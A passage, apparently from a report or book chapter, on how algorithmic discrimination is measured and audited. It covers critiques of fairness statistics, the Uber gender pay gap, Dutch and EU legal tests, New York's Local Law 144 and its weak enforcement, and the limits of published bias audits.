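But matched applications also have matched addresses, so an experiment on the employer that marks people down for living in Y would find no discrimination. Narayanan makes a similar criticism of a study of car dealers in which Black and white testers wore the same clothes, although dealers may judge people partly by their clothing. He concludes that such experiments drastically underestimate discrimination. They do miss discrimination based on address or clothing, but they can't show how much they miss.

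Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. I* (2019) presents a deeper objection from the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann. On this account, race is a social category made up of practices, institutions and expectations, including unequal access to schooling and jobs. An experiment that changes only the name and holds all of this constant can't isolate "the effect of race", because it holds constant much of what race is. The essay points out that researchers compare the names Greg and Jamal, not Katie and Claire. Preferring Claires to Katies would merely be irrational, but preferring Gregs to Jamals matters because of the history those names evoke.

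This objection applies more to how researchers describe the result than to the result itself. Employers replied less often to the same résumé when it had a Black-sounding name, which is discrimination on either account of race. The objection matters most when an experiment finds no difference in replies, because that would show only that employers did not react to the name.

### Why women earned less at Uber

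Economists and their critics disagreed over this question in the case of drivers' pay. In *The Gender Earnings Gap in the Gig Economy*, Cook, Diamond and colleagues (2021) examined more than a million Uber drivers in the United States and found that women earned about 7% less an hour than men. The pay formula did not use a driver's sex and riders could not choose their driver, so the researchers looked for other causes. They attributed the whole gap to differences in experience on the platform, where drivers preferred or were able to work, and driving speed. They also considered whether riders cancelled when they saw a woman's name, and concluded that discrimination by riders did not explain the gap.

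That is useful evidence on whether Uber or its riders paid women less for the same work. A regulator who suspected the pay formula would know to look for other causes.

Narayanan, who criticised the 2018 version, thinks all three explanations may contain discrimination. Women may avoid some neighbourhoods because those areas are unsafe for them, and may have less experience because harassment drives them off the platform. They may drive more slowly because passengers would give low ratings to women who drive fast. If so, adjusting for these factors removes the effect of discrimination from the measured gap, as adjusting for district did. Someone who accepted the study's explanations might conclude that women should drive faster. Narayanan also objects that the paper devotes 71 pages to a 7% pay gap but does not investigate why women were, by his account, 2.7 times as likely as men to leave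 the platform. Several of the paper's authors worked for Uber.

The published abstract is a little closer to Narayanan's position, because it refers to "preferences and constraints" over where to work, while the 2018 abstract mentioned only "preferences". But he offers no direct evidence that harassment caused the gap. Women might also leave because of childcare or a better job. He also doesn't give the period that the 2.7 ratio covers, and the ratio would tend to shrink over a longer period as more drivers of both sexes leave. Complaint records and interviews with women who had left could test his explanation, but the researchers had no data on complaints.

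### The case for counting

Interviews with former drivers could show that harassment made some of them leave, but not how many. Counting can also reveal patterns that the people affected can't see. Narayanan repeats the story of a British screenwriter who was surprised to learn from a researcher that women made up only 20% of the profession. Screenwriters rarely meet one another, and she had never thought about it. He also praises research on the "glass cliff", which found that companies are more likely to appoint women and ethnic minorities as chief executive when the business is already struggling, and that a white man tends to replace them if it then does badly. Someone appointed to such a job can't see this pattern from their own appointment alone.

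The feminist sociologist Ann Oakley criticised the detached way social scientists interviewed women, and Narayanan cites this early work as an example of feminist scepticism about quantitative methods. She later adopted those methods and became a prominent defender of them. In *Paradigm Wars* (1999), she argued that they help distinguish individual experience from collective oppression. For example, a woman who misses a promotion can't tell from her own case whether she had a bad manager or whether the same thing happens to thousands of others.

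Statistics can also correct mistaken impressions. Without them, few people would have guessed that Amsterdam's caseworkers were biased against Dutch nationals. In court, an employer can dismiss one rejected applicant's story as an exception, but not a pattern across thousands of applications.

Some defenders of statistics also reject the usual fairness measures. Sam Corbett-Davies, Sharad Goel and colleagues argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that a gap in error rates is poor evidence of discrimination. Even when a decision-maker applies the same standard to accurate risk estimates, error rates can differ because the groups' risks differ. They prefer to weigh each policy's benefits and drawbacks directly, and they warn that forcing a measure to be equal can hurt the people it is supposed to protect. For example, a bank that approves more loans to equalise its approval rates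 may lend to people who can't repay and then lose their homes. The argument is strongest where the risk estimates are sound. If prejudice has affected the labels, as it may in a welfare office, two people with the same score may not pose the same risk.

### Harms that everyone suffers

A comparison between groups can miss a harm that affects all of them. Narayanan describes hiring software that scores candidates on a 30-second video. In one experiment, putting a bookshelf in the background substantially changed the score. He calls such tools elaborate random number generators. A true random number generator would, with enough applicants, pass the four-fifths rule, because it would reject every group at about the same rate. Applicants would still waste their time and get no explanation and no way to do better next time. In Narayanan's experience, regulators who examine these tools care mainly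 about disparate impact.

Surveillance can also affect all groups alike. Narayanan and his students spent about two years trying to detect discriminatory advertising and prices online, but their methods were too weak. However, the data they collected showed, without any comparison between groups, that websites and apps were full of hidden trackers. They published about a dozen papers on the trackers, which helped persuade companies such as Apple to restrict tracking.

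Group disparity statistics can miss harm that falls equally on every group. If a benefits agency sends inspectors to search claimants' bedrooms for signs of a partner, and visits 5% of each group, the disparate impact ratio is 1 even though everyone visited has been humiliated. An agency can also improve its ratio by doing more harm. For example, if it wrongly flags 10% of one group and 20% of another, it can close the gap by wrongly flagging 20% of both.

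Statistics can measure these harms, even without comparing groups. An auditor can count how many homes the inspectors searched and how many searches found nothing. But someone has to recognise a harm before anyone can count it, and recognising humiliation usually means listening to the people who went through it.

A narrow focus on disparities can also obscure a simple remedy. Researchers in New York studied why so many people summonsed for minor offences failed to appear in court, and found that many could not understand the summons form. Redesigning the form and sending text reminders substantially reduced missed appearances. Equalising error rates across groups in a tool that predicts who will miss court would not have fixed the form.

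### What fairness measures cannot settle in law

In European law, a disparity counts as indirect discrimination only if a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without adequate justification. In *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, Weerts (2026) examined how closely the usual measures match that test. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (College voor de Rechten van de Mens) commissioned the study, which draws on existing research and interviews with 14 data professionals in public and semi-public organisations.

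Weerts identifies four matters that someone must decide before a comparison has any legal meaning.

- **What counts as a disadvantage.** In a fraud check, being selected is a disadvantage even if no penalty follows.
- **Which characteristics the law protects.** The Dutch equal treatment act covers ethnicity and sex, for example, but not level of education.
- **Whom to compare.** For checks on small businesses in one sector, the comparison should be with other businesses in that sector, not the Dutch population.
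- **How large a gap requires action.** The four-fifths rule has no standing in the Netherlands, and even in the United States it doesn't settle a case.

Once those decisions are made, statistics can show that a rule affects groups differently. The organisation then has to show that the rule serves a legitimate aim and is suitable, necessary and proportionate.

Suppose an agency makes 1,000 checks a year. Random selection would uncover 40 cases of misuse and the agency's formula uncovers 80, so the formula is suitable for finding misuse. Weerts explains that an alternative can be reasonable even if it is slightly less effective, so if a version without postcodes would find 75 cases and remove most of the disparity, the original formula is not necessary. If no such version exists, statistics can inform the decision, but someone must still judge whether the 40 additional cases justify the burden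 on innocent people in one group.

Accuracy alone does not justify using a model, because the model may accurately predict the wrong thing. Weerts cites an American algorithm that used the cost of patients' care as a measure of their need for it. The health system spent less on patients of colour, who were on average less well insured, so the algorithm gave them lower scores than equally ill white patients. Similarly, a fraud model may predict honest mistakes instead of fraud, and such mistakes could be more common among people whose first language is not Dutch.

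The interviewees said proportionality was one of their greatest difficulties, and several said that such decisions should not be left to them. One pointed out that selection rates of 25% and 30% can be presented as a gap of 5 percentage points or of 20%. None of them used the automatic "debiasing" methods developed by computer scientists, which typically make a model satisfy a fairness measure regardless of what caused the gap. Fourteen interviews can't show how common these views are.

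*Onderzoek kwantitatieve methoden om algoritmische discriminatie te meten en te voorkomen* (College voor de Rechten van de Mens, 2026), the institute's summary of the study, advises organisations not to use a variable if the statistics leave them in doubt about it. That puts the burden of proof on the organisation, much as Narayanan wants. The institute also notes that courts sometimes use statistics to establish discrimination but have no uniform method.

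In *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, an article in Eindhoven University of Technology's news magazine, Cursor, Weerts says that a carefully built fraud algorithm should be possible in some cases. But she wonders whether the money needed for all the experts would be better spent on preventing fraud.

### Better tests and longer histories

Better statistics might remove some of the limitations. In the doctoral thesis *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Graz University of Technology, 2026), Ferrara criticises auditors who compute a single score and compare it with a fixed threshold. Ferrara proposes hypothesis tests suited to the size of each group, including a method for small groups, and two tools to examine what underlies the overall gap.

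The CONDOR tool checks whether a ranking still depends on group membership after accounting for legitimate, job-related information. The Equal Treatment Inspector calculates how much each input contributed to each decision, then trains a second model to predict people's group from those contributions. If the second model does better than chance, the original model treats the groups differently, even if their outcomes are equal. For example, a model might give women extra points for one characteristic and deduct the same number for another.

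The two tools would give different results for the employer that marks people down for living in district Y. If the auditor lists district as legitimate information, CONDOR will find nothing, because the groups have equal chances within each district. The Equal Treatment Inspector will find that district raised some applicants' scores and lowered others'. It will be right 80% of the time if it predicts group A for the first set and group B for the second. An auditor still has to decide whether district is a legitimate reason to reject someone.

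Ferrara uses "structural" to mean the effects of networks and rankings, such as a recommendation system that makes well-connected people even more visible. In debates about discrimination, the word usually refers to institutions and inherited conditions that keep a group at a disadvantage, even if no one making decisions today is prejudiced. The Staatscommissie, a Dutch state commission, gave an example in 2026. If authorities have watched some groups more closely than others, a model trained on the authorities' records can reinforce that inequality. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) likewise argues that risk profiling has to be understood in its historical and social context.

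Much of the evidence for structural accounts is statistical, but it covers decades or generations. Narayanan cites research by Ellora Derenoncourt and colleagues, who traced the present wealth gap between white and Black Americans, about six to one per person, back to the end of slavery. He wants researchers to build more datasets of this kind and spend less time on the data companies happen to release.

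He goes further and calls the attempt to separate discrimination from inequality "a fool's errand". The DUO case counts against that. Auditors compared each step of the process and found that most of the disparity arose when staff chose whom to visit, a practice the agency could stop. A history of housing and education in the Netherlands would help explain why distance and type of education were proxies, but it would not have shown where in the process most of the disparity arose.

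### What evidence could settle

Researchers could help decide who should bear the burden of proof by investigating a random sample of employers with large disparities and counting how many can justify them. If few can, courts and regulators would have good reason to presume discrimination in similar cases. They would still have to weigh the harm of accusing an innocent employer against the harm of missing one that discriminates.

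Resolving the dispute over small biases would require records that follow the same employees for many years and link their reviews to assignments and promotions. Companies could also ask managers to score identical work under different names. A consistent 2.5% difference would support the first part of Narayanan's model, and the promotion records would show whether the difference accumulates as he supposes.

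The most useful evidence about a control variable shows whether it matters for the job. The employer could hire some applicants from district Y at random and compare their work with that of recruits from X. If the recruits from Y did equally well, the employer would have no good reason to consider district when hiring. If they did worse because of poor schooling, people would still disagree about whether an employer should disregard the effects of past injustice.

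Researchers could use regulators' files to test the claim that disparity measures draw attention away from other harms. They could compare what people complain about with what regulators choose to investigate, before and after the measures came into use.

Part of the disagreement is about what makes discrimination wrong, and so what an auditor should look for. *Relative notions of fairness* describes six accounts and considers none complete. If discrimination is wrong because it relies on irrelevant characteristics, a test of how well those characteristics predict performance is directly relevant. If it is wrong because it stems from prejudice, emails and interviews may reveal more than outcomes do. If it is wrong because it demeans people, equal selection rates can't show that a practice is acceptable.

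## Who can carry out such an audit, and what follows from it?

Few auditors can get access to both the organisation under suspicion and the people it makes decisions about. The organisation usually holds most of the evidence, including the outcome records, the emails and the staff who can explain them, but the people affected know what happened to them after the decisions.

### Access and independence

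The table compares the usual position of each type of auditor, although individual cases vary.

| Auditor | Code and outcome data | Staff and affected people | Main threat to independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Usually the best access, except to a vendor's software | Easy access to staff, but affected people may fear reprisals | Managers can limit the scope or bury the findings |
| Paid outside auditor | Whatever the contract allows | Whomever the client agrees to | The client can hire someone else next time |
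| Regulator | Can often demand both | Can question staff and receive complaints | Small budgets and political pressure |
| Journalist | Public records requests and leaks | Often finds affected people and former staff | Needs a publishable story |
| Academic | Negotiated access or tests from outside | Interviews, usually after an ethics review | Funders, and the hope of future access |
| Community group | Rarely any | Has the trust of affected people | Has a cause to defend |

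An internal team can start work before a system harms anyone. But the team reports to the managers whose decisions it examines, and a vendor may withhold information about its system even from customers. Barcelona's employment agency, for example, could not see how TalentClue matched candidates.

Hiring an outsider doesn't remove the problem, because the client can restrict what the auditor examines. *Making Algorithms Public* (Geiger, Tandon and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of HireVue, which sells software for screening job candidates. HireVue hired an independent firm but did not let it examine the most controversial features, including facial analysis. The firm found no bias. The team that pymetrics paid could publish whatever it found, but it had also agreed in advance not to question certain things.

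Some of the best evidence on how to pay auditors comes from pollution control. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran a randomised trial of environmental audits in the Indian state of Gujarat in which factories no longer chose their auditors, a central fund paid the fees, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. The trial tested these changes together, so it can't show how much each one mattered. Judgements about discrimination are also harder to repeat than chimney readings.

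Outsiders who take no money from the organisation can choose their own questions, but the organisation may not answer them. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Examining the Black Box* (2020), researchers and journalists had carried out most published bias audits, generally by comparing a system's inputs and outputs without seeing its code. Companies can also obstruct outside audits. The research group AlgorithmWatch stopped a study of Instagram under pressure from Meta, which owns Instagram. The makers of ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunfire in cities, resisted a full audit, and Geiger and colleagues consider it too dangerous for outsiders to test the system themselves.

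Regulators can sometimes compel an organisation to cooperate, but Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) point out in *Access Denied* that data protection authorities may lack the resources for such audits and usually investigate in other ways.

No single auditor has everything an audit of this kind needs, so the most informative investigations have tended to involve several. The DUO case, for example, drew on the work of lawyers, journalists, consultants, the national statistics office and the data protection authority.

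### Three ways around missing data

Organisations often refuse to share individual records because of privacy law, and the records they do share may be too altered to use. Zaccour and colleagues simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending and the other health coverage. They found that removing information from individual records or anonymising them could make estimates of group disparities much less accurate. Some organisations offer *synthetic data*, artificial records that imitate the statistical properties of the real ones. But the software that creates them can leave out unusual people, who are more likely to belong to minorities.

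Alternatively, the data holder can run the auditor's tests and return the totals, as Amsterdam did for Lighthouse Reports. The auditor then has to trust the holder to use the right records, run the code unchanged and return every result. To check this, the auditor can include a few tests with answers already known from other sources, or ask an independent person to watch. Neither precaution would reveal whether caseworkers had labelled innocent people as suspicious.

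A statistics office can instead link an agency's records to information about people's backgrounds and publish totals for each group. The office has less at stake than the agency, but the auditor still has to trust the agency to send a complete and correct list. DUO's first extracts, for example, included data from the wrong years. The auditor must also accept the office's categories and privacy rules. If the office rounds counts to the nearest ten, 14 selected people in one group and 6 in another of the same size both become 10, and a disparity of more than two to one disappears. The auditor also can't identify individuals from totals, so they have to find case studies elsewhere.

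People can also donate their own data. For the Who Targets Me project, volunteers installed a browser extension that recorded the political advertisements they saw. In the European Union, a benefit claimant can ask an agency for a copy of their file and give it to an auditor. The auditor then has to make the strong assumption that donors resemble everyone else. Suppose an agency flags 100 of 1,000 people in each of two groups. A tenth of the unflagged people in each group donate their files. Half of the flagged people in group A also donate, but only a fifth of those in group B do. The flagging rates in the donated files will be about 36% for group A and 18% for group B, although the true rate is 10% in both.

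One advantage of donated data for a socio-technical audit is that the auditor can interview the same people whose records are in the statistics. Donated data may also be the only option if an agency refuses to cooperate, as Denmark's did, because the other two methods need the agency's help.

### New York's test for hiring tools

A law can make auditors' access less dependent on companies' goodwill. New York City was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software, through Local Law 144. The law dates from 2021, took effect in January 2023 and became enforceable on 5 July 2023, according to the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*.

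Employers who use an "automated employment decision tool" must have an independent auditor test it every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor calculates disparate impact ratios, which the law calls "impact ratios", by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, with the most-selected group as the reference. As *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) explains, the published summary must give the source of the data and the number of people whose category is unknown.

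The required test doesn't cover age or disability. Employers can pool their data with other users of the same software, although pooling can hide adverse impact, as it did in the pymetrics data. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very poor result and still comply. An auditor may interview applicants but doesn't have to, and the required summary consists of numbers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules leave auditors to decide how to gain access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

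In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested whether a job seeker could find the required information. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites and job pages of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers checked what the students found and wrote to the employers to ask what the search had missed. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%). Only 11 had published both.

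The study does not show that the other 373 employers broke the law by publishing no audit. The law applies only if an employer relies solely on a tool's output, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two employers can therefore use the same software but have different legal duties, and outsiders can't see which of them the law covers. Wright and colleagues call it "null compliance" when nobody can tell whether missing paperwork is a violation. *Applied and Filtered* describes all 391 as covered employers, which the study did not establish. The students also didn't apply for jobs, so they would have missed notices sent to applicants. The sample consisted mainly of employers that hire Cornell graduates.

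Only nine (2%) of the 386 published ratios were below 0.80, but Wright and colleagues suspect that employers withheld bad results. In a related set of interviews, auditors said that many hiring tools fail the four-fifths rule, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down a report that contained ratios below 0.80.

Selective publication could easily produce such a pattern. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and 60 pass. If half of those that pass publish their results, but only 5 of the 40 that fail do, 30 of the 35 published audits (86%) will be passes. Employers have a reason to withhold failing results. The maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, while a published ratio below 0.80 could help someone bring a more expensive discrimination case.

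Employers had also left out a fifth of the ratios, mostly for Indigenous groups, because the rules allow them to omit a group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The rule avoids unreliable percentages, but the audit then includes no other evidence of how the tool treats these applicants. A few interviews could at least have shown what problems they met.

### The official review

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, judged New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that the city's enforcement department had reviewed published audits from 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

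The Comptroller's staff also telephoned the city's public helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer in question. Auditors can discover such failures by following a process as a member of the public would. With only the department's figures, they might have taken the lack of complaints as a sign that there were no problems.

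The department replied that there was no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints, create a process for finding unreported violations, or fully investigate the ones the Comptroller had identified. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that it did have this power and rarely used it.

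Enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's November briefing, *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), tells businesses to expect more aggressive action from the department, which has a new commissioner and more money and staff. The forecast covers the department's work in general, so it is weak evidence about Local Law 144.

### What European law requires

Under Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act, very large online platforms and search engines must pay for an independent audit every year. These audits check compliance with the Act's duties, which include managing risks to fundamental rights, but the Act doesn't require auditors to compare outcomes between groups.

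*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) analysed four of the first reports, published in late 2024. The accountancy firm EY had audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG had audited TikTok. The paper compared how the auditors had checked compliance with the rules on recommendation systems, advertising to minors and the use of sensitive data in advertising.

The Act prohibits advertising based on profiling when a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that a user is a minor. Meta's auditors took this to mean the age the user had stated, although children often lie about their age online. The reports on Facebook and Instagram were nearly identical. YouTube's auditors said they had confirmed that the platform sorted adults from minors with reasonable accuracy, but gave no figures. KPMG admitted that it lacked the evidence to judge whether TikTok's recommendation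 settings had worked properly throughout the period.

Solarova and colleagues observe that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditors admitted such limits, while vaguer claims about other platforms passed. If this pattern is general, auditors have an incentive to hide their doubts. But TikTok's was the only one of the four reports that came from KPMG, so the difference could be due to the firm or the platform. The researchers also saw only the public versions, and the confidential annexes may describe more testing.

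The auditors followed a standard that grew out of financial auditing. Its methods include inspecting documents, watching procedures and questioning knowledgeable people, typically managers. The rules require relevant, sufficient and reliable evidence, so auditors may interview users but don't have to. In these four reports, they checked whether a setting existed or changed the output, but not whether people could understand it or notice its effects. Solarova and colleagues propose tests with simulated users, which would show how an algorithm behaves but not how real people experience it.

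Article 27 of the EU's AI Act instead requires some organisations to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use certain high-risk systems. The duty covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. They must describe how they will use the system, whom it is likely to affect, what specific harm it might do, how people will oversee it and how they will handle complaints. They then notify a supervisory authority of the results.

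The assessment doesn't require disparity statistics or an independent auditor. The Act's preamble encourages organisations to involve representatives of the groups a system may affect, but Article 27 doesn't oblige them to. Most private employers don't have to carry out the assessment, even though the Act classes hiring software as high-risk. A hand-written formula like DUO's might also fall outside the Act's definition of AI.

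These duties were due to apply from August 2026. *Applied and Filtered* reports that a package agreed in May 2026 moved the deadline for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. The Act will also require suppliers to monitor their systems after sale, but *Applied and Filtered* points out that much of the data they need, such as who applied and who reached a shortlist, belongs to their customers.

### Do audits change anything?

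The best-known success is *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that labelled faces as male or female. The software made the most mistakes on women with darker skin. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, a repeat of the test about a year later found that all three companies had released new versions with smaller gaps. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points.

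The repeat test, by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini, also included two companies that the first audit had not named. Amazon's software misclassified about 31% of darker-skinned women, and Kairos's about 23%. This suggests that public attention, and not just general progress in the technology, prompted the improvements. The evidence isn't conclusive, because nobody had measured those two companies' earlier error rates.

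Geiger and colleagues also point out that critics of police surveillance did not want more accurate facial recognition, because police use it disproportionately in minority neighbourhoods. The companies had reduced the disparity without addressing that harm. However, the audit did give its authors a public platform, and Buolamwini testified before the US Congress about the technology. The audit also lent credibility to later calls for government agencies to stop using it.

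Such successes may not be typical. In a 2024 review of 341 AI audits, Abeba Birhane and colleagues concluded that only some had led to the accountability their authors wanted. *Applied and Filtered* lists the obstacles identified in the review, including narrow scope, missing organisational context and poor access to the people involved. Zaccour and colleagues explain that the review treats "ecosystem audits", which examine a system's social surroundings, as a separate type. These come closest to socio-technical audits, but they need broad access to an organisation, which outsiders rarely get.

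A 2022 survey of auditors by Sasha Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini recommended clear standards, mandatory disclosure of key findings and directly involving the people most likely to be harmed. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* cites it for the view that the lack of agreed reporting standards was a bigger problem for the field than the lack of methods. New York has since tested part of the survey's advice by specifying the calculations and requiring publication. Few audits have been published, which suggests that standards achieve little if employers can decide whether the law applies to them and the city rarely checks.

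Wright and colleagues still see some benefit. One employer told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York, and they expect other employers to think harder about what their software does. But they could not determine whether discrimination had fallen. An employer that abandons software may return to biased recruiters, and the law doesn't require it to publish their selection rates.

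When audits have led to redress, as in the DUO case, someone usually had the power to order or fund it. Without such support, a published audit depends on embarrassing the audited organization, which works better on a company with competitors than on an agency whose claimants can't go elsewhere.

### When a pass protects a harmful system

A weak audit can be worse than none if it persuades people to stop asking questions. HireVue could point to a finding of no bias even though the auditors had not examined its most disputed features. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, studied 116 audits published under Local Law 144 and found that they did not fully evaluate bias, although employers and vendors had suggested they did. Researchers call this kind of reassurance *audit-washing*. Zaccour and colleagues warn that organisations can do the same by releasing poor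 data, which makes them look open while hiding disparities.

Supporters of narrow tests can reply that a regulator can enforce them. A missing ratio is easy to spot, and the Comptroller's staff found potential violations by reviewing published audits. A duty to consult affected people "meaningfully" would be much harder to check. Vague duties also risk inconsistency, as in the European platform audits, where auditors interpreted the same rule in very different ways.

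The reply is sound, but a precise calculation isn't enough. New York specified the ratio carefully but let employers decide whether they had to calculate it. Wright and colleagues would apply the law to any software that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer uses it. They also propose a central register of audits and a minimum ratio. A minimum would let the city stop the worst tools, but it would also give employers a stronger reason to hide bad results. The civil liberties group NYCLU also wants to ban tools with a disparate impact, and wants audits to centre on the communities they affect most.

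A law could combine the two approaches by requiring an organisation to pay for a fuller audit, with interviews and case files, if the narrow test gives a low ratio. Complaints would also have to trigger the fuller audit, because a simple ratio test of DUO's formula would have missed the problem in 2019. Every published pass should list the groups, stages and harms the auditor did not examine. In a later study of facial recognition, Raji, Gebru and colleagues called passing such a test a "low bar not to be caught tripping over" and made a similar recommendation.

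### Time, money and the people interviewed

Fuller audits are slow, and Amnesty International's work in Denmark took nearly two years. Even Wright and colleagues' search for published reports took up to 310 hours in total, because 155 students each checked four employers and spent up to half an hour on each one.

For the benefits agency in Maria's case, an auditor might interview 24 claimants for two hours each and spend ten hours transcribing and analysing each interview. That comes to 288 hours, or about seven weeks of full-time work, not counting the statistical work. This is practical for a system that screens thousands of people, but not for every small change to the software. The agency could recalculate its disparity statistics each month and repeat the interviews when the figures shift, the rules change or a new kind of complaint appears.

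The claimants would spend 48 hours in total, and some would lose wages or pay for childcare. The burden can also be emotional, as in the VioGén audit, where women had to recall police interviews about a partner's violence. Auditors can reduce these demands by reading existing complaints first, paying participants and letting them skip questions or withdraw. They should also tell people before the interview whether anyone has agreed to act on the findings, so that nobody relives a painful experience wrongly believing that it will get their money back.
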